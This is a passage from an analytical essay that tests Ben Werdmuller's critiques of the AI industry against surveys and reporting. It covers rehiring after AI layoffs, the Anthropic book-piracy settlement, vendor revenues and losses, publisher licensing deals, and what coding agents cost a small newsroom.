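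The survey's own results are less one-sided. According to Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), 21.4% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the roles without problems, and another 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them. Yet only 8.4% would do it all again the same way. Werdmuller suggested that the 21% who reported full success might be lying. He didn't express similar suspicion of Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find jobs and ends its report by recommending its workforce planning product.

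Other counts of rehiring are lower. *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports a survey of 1,365 Canadian hiring managers by the recruitment firm Robert Half, in which 34% of employers that had cut jobs during early AI adoption had since restored those jobs or similar ones. Axios, in *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), cites payroll-style records from 142 companies with 2.4 million employees, which show that about 5.3% of laid-off workers had returned to their old employer. That figure covers every kind of layoff and leaves out roles that went to someone new, so it doesn't contradict the surveys, but it makes a general rush to rehire look unlikely. S&P Global found that, over the past year, the share of companies reporting fewer staff because of AI was five percentage points higher than the share reporting more.

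Rehiring shows whether AI can replace employees, which is a different question from whether organizations that avoid it fall behind. A company might regret its layoffs and still gain a lot by giving the same tools to the people who stayed. Werdmuller makes the same point in *The honest truth about leaders who want to replace their workers with AI*, where he mocks executives who build one working demo with Claude Code and wonder why they employ so many people. Testing his promise would require comparing similar organizations that did and didn't adopt AI, and none of these surveys does that.

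The speed of change helps his case in one way. A newsroom that ignored coding tools in 2024 and started in the spring of 2026 avoided two years of closely supervising them and got a better product. But waiting becomes a disadvantage when a tool works and competitors are using it. He has more or less accepted this for software teams, since *Good vibes, bad vendors* concludes that it is better to roll the tools out than not.

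His advice to judge products by what they do today therefore produces judgments that can go out of date. Someone who tested coding agents in August 2025 would have been right to call them unreliable, but that judgment would have been wrong by the following March. An outdated judgment is easy to correct when it affects only a monthly subscription. It is much harder to correct for decisions that take years to show results, such as whether to train junior engineers, because those depend on what the tools will do later. Werdmuller makes predictions of this kind himself when he warns about lost skills and dependence on one supplier, but he judges AI's benefits only by what it can do now. That is a sensible way to treat a salesman's promises, but a newsroom planning its staff for 2029 needs to estimate both future risks and future benefits.

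## Who profits from AI: his account of the business model

Werdmuller's worry about depending on one supplier comes from a view of the AI business that he first set out in *An AI capitalism primer*. He wrote it around September 2023, after someone asked him how AI would make money, and for whom.

Werdmuller argued that vendors had trained their models on a large share of everything people have ever published and had paid for very little of it. Building and running a model also takes so much computing power that most companies find it cheaper to rent one than to make their own. Even Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI. Each time someone uses a model, he argued, its owner gets more data to improve it, so the vendors with the most users pull further ahead. People who get an answer from ChatGPT or at the top of Google's results have little reason to visit the sites it came from. Those sites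 used to let Google copy their pages because Google sent them readers. Werdmuller concluded that people are both the customer and the product, because they supply the writing and the questions, then pay to have it all "returned to us, laundered for our convenience".

In *Evaluating AI*, Werdmuller argued that technology companies openly aim for monopoly, and cited the investor Peter Thiel's view that "competition is for losers". He added that vendors need data from inside their customers' businesses to sell to every industry. In *Good vibes, bad vendors*, he wrote that vendors were selling below cost, had no credible path to profit and might not survive.

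Monopoly and bankruptcy could both happen if one or two vendors outlast the rest, though it is a little odd to fear both for the same companies. A buyer has to prepare for higher prices in the first case and for losing its supplier in the second.

### Who paid for the books?

Werdmuller thought that scraping public web pages was legal, and should be, but that using pirated books and licensed media was clearly illegal. An American judge, William Alsup, has since ruled on part of this in a case that three authors brought against Anthropic. In June 2025 he found that training a model on books was fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them for training. But he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate sites and keeping them in a permanent library. Anthropic then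 agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books.

Werdmuller was right about the piracy, but the ruling gives little support to his broader view that vendors owe writers for the training itself. In a 2023 link post, he objected that a person who reads a book "would have had to pay for that book". Alsup took a similar position, that a vendor must obtain its copy lawfully but owes the author nothing more. Other judges may disagree. Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal.

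Werdmuller also predicted in 2025 that authors with money and representation would gain most from such lawsuits. The settlement covered only books that someone had registered with the US Copyright Office, so bloggers had no claim. (Werdmuller is one of them. His site lets people reuse his writing for free, but not commercially.)

In 2023 he wrote that AI companies' business models depended on not paying for copyrighted work. That is hard to believe now, because a company of Anthropic's size can afford to pay authors something. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the settlement would cost it about eight days' sales.

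### Does every user make the models better?

Werdmuller used Microsoft Office as an example of how use improves the models. He wrote that OpenAI's models got better every time someone used them while writing a document or editing a spreadsheet, because each use sent data directly back to OpenAI.

He was probably wrong about this even in 2023. When Microsoft announced its AI assistant for Office that March, it said the underlying models didn't train on customers' files or prompts. OpenAI made the same promise that month for data businesses sent through its API, and Anthropic's commercial terms also rule out such training. But OpenAI may train on conversations from a personal ChatGPT account unless the user turns this off, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy for personal Claude accounts in 2025.

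By 2025 Werdmuller was distinguishing between training on customers' data and receiving it. In *Evaluating AI*, he acknowledged that vendors often promise not to train on data from certain subscriptions, but pointed out that the data still reaches their servers. Someone who uses the AI features in Slack or Notion may also be sending data to OpenAI or Anthropic without signing up with either. A newsroom with confidential sources has to worry about this regardless of the vendor's training policy.

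He was more accurate about advertising. In 2023 he warned that other companies could use what people tell a chatbot to sell to them more effectively. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads a "last resort". Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that by August the company expected ads to bring in $1 billion a year. That is only about 2% of the $50 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) that OpenAI reported in October. So far, OpenAI makes most of its money from its users rather than from advertisers.

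### How lasting is the lead?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and OpenAI had $6.7 billion, even though OpenAI had started with by far the most popular chatbot. If use made a model better, nobody should have been able to catch OpenAI. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, attributes the gap largely to Claude Code's success with businesses while ChatGPT's growth stalled. OpenAI then released new models and cut its prices aggressively, and its revenue rose by almost half in the next quarter, so neither company looks much like a monopolist.

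Prices have also fallen quickly. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. Some developers, including DeepSeek with R1, publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models. In spring 2023 Werdmuller himself linked to a leaked Google memo which argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against free models, but a few months later he wrote that the vendors' moat would grow.

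Werdmuller was right that most companies would end up renting AI from a few vendors, and computing costs explain this better than anything the models learn from their users. OpenAI has raised around $180 billion, according to Wheatley. A new competitor can download a good model for free, but it can't easily raise that much money to build a better one.

### What publishers got

The low share of ChatGPT users who say they click through to links fits Werdmuller's claim that answers replace visits, but it doesn't show how many of the rest would have visited a news site without ChatGPT.

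Werdmuller liked one attempt to make up for the loss. In July 2024 the AI search company Perplexity offered publishers, including *Time*, *Der Spiegel* and *The Texas Tribune*, a share of its ad revenue whenever an answer used their work. "Now we're talking," he wrote. He thought the offer set a really good precedent, though he wondered whether people who blogged on WordPress.com's free plan would see any of the money.

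Perplexity's advertising business stayed small, so a share of its ad revenue was worth little. In August 2025 the company announced a different plan to give publishers 80% of the revenue from a new subscription, and it set aside $42.5 million to pay them. If 300 publishers split that equally, each would get about $142,000. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, had already sued Perplexity for copyright infringement.

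Also in 2024, Werdmuller warned that nobody was coming to save the news industry, "and certainly not the AI vendors". In his view, they don't care whether newsrooms survive and "just want the training data". His praise for Perplexity is consistent with this, since a company can pay for what it uses without caring what happens to the seller.

The biggest deals support his warning. In 2024, News Corp agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI for a reported $250 million or more over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or half of one percent of the company's annual revenue of about $10 billion at the time. The money helps, but it wouldn't save a failing newspaper group, and a small newsroom has much less to bargain with.

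### Selling below cost and losing money

A vendor can make money on every answer it sells and still lose billions, if it spends even more on developing the next model. OpenAI's audited accounts show the difference. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and fierce critic of the industry, obtained them, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives these figures:

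| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly delivering the service) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI spent about $57 to deliver each $100 of sales in 2025, down from $72 the year before. Anthropic's costs seem similar. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated from data on Anthropic's computing that the company kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after delivery costs. On average, then, neither company was selling its service for less than it cost to deliver.

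Werdmuller's claim could still be true of particular products. An engineer who runs coding agents all day on a fixed monthly subscription may well use more computing than the subscription pays for, but the average would not show this because it includes lighter users. He could also reply that research is a running cost, because a vendor that stopped developing new models would soon lose its customers. If he meant the full cost of staying in business, OpenAI's prices in 2025 were far too low to cover it.

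The accounts also complicate his 2023 view that those making money from AI were mostly the vendors of giant models. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its entire revenue, chiefly to train and run its models. Werdmuller's 2025 essay fits this better, since it describes Microsoft and Amazon as wanting to supply the infrastructure.

### Will the vendors survive?

In 2023 Werdmuller wrote that OpenAI was "very far from profitability" because it had lost $540 million the year before. Dina reports that in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, or $540 million every four and a half days. Losses were growing more slowly than revenue, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in three months.

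Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Its operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue, and it reports a 15% profit margin excluding costs such as paying employees in stock. It also counts sales through its cloud partners more generously than OpenAI does, so its lead in revenue is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is misleading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, because notes that investors can convert into shares had gone up in value. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

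The vendors have a reasonable case for spending ahead of revenue. Data centers take years to build, so a vendor that waits for customers before ordering capacity will have nothing to sell them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued that people should judge each model as a separate investment. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion the next year, after running costs. If the company spends $10 billion that year training a successor, it reports a loss of $8 billion, even though the first model earned twice its training cost.

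Anthropic's results give this some support. In late 2025 it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, but by the second quarter of 2026 it took in more than two dollars, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). But each model has to sell for long enough to pay for itself, and it has little time to do so if a competitor can match it a year later at a thirteenth of the cost.

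AI companies will also have to pay some of their bills even if demand falls short. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's infrastructure contracts, of which the company can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion. That equals six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. But it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is unlikely to go out of business soon. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Wheatley reports that its contracts assume hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. The $50 billion it reported in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore.

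Werdmuller's doubts about a credible path to profit still fit OpenAI, then, but Anthropic has come a long way since he wrote them down.

### A small newsroom's bill

Werdmuller cites a cost of "hundreds of dollars a week" per engineer. At $300 a week, a newsroom with five engineers would pay $78,000 a year. If the vendor tripled its price, the newsroom would have to find another $156,000 a year for the same work.

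He advises companies to keep their alternatives open. In *Good vibes, bad vendors*, he points out that source code is plain text, which any tool can read, so no AI vendor can yet lock a customer in. He tells companies to reject anything that would change this, such as a programming language that only one vendor's tools support. If a rival still charged $300 a week, switching would save the $156,000 a year, minus the cost of the move. If each engineer lost two weeks to the change, and an engineer's week cost the newsroom $3,000, the move would cost $30,000, leaving a saving of $126,000 in the first year.

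An account with a second vendor helps a newsroom if only one vendor raises its prices. If Werdmuller is right that they all charge too little, they may all have to charge more, and the newsroom would then need a model it could run without them. He suggests Aider and Cline, coding tools that work with any model, including one on an organization's own computers, but he admits that most small organizations can't afford the hardware.

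So far prices have fallen instead. At Epoch AI's rate, work that costs $300 today would cost about $23 next year. Few engineers will see their bills fall that far, though, because they tend to move to the newest model and give it more to do. A newsroom's bill could triple without any vendor raising its prices, and in that case a spending limit would help more than a second supplier.
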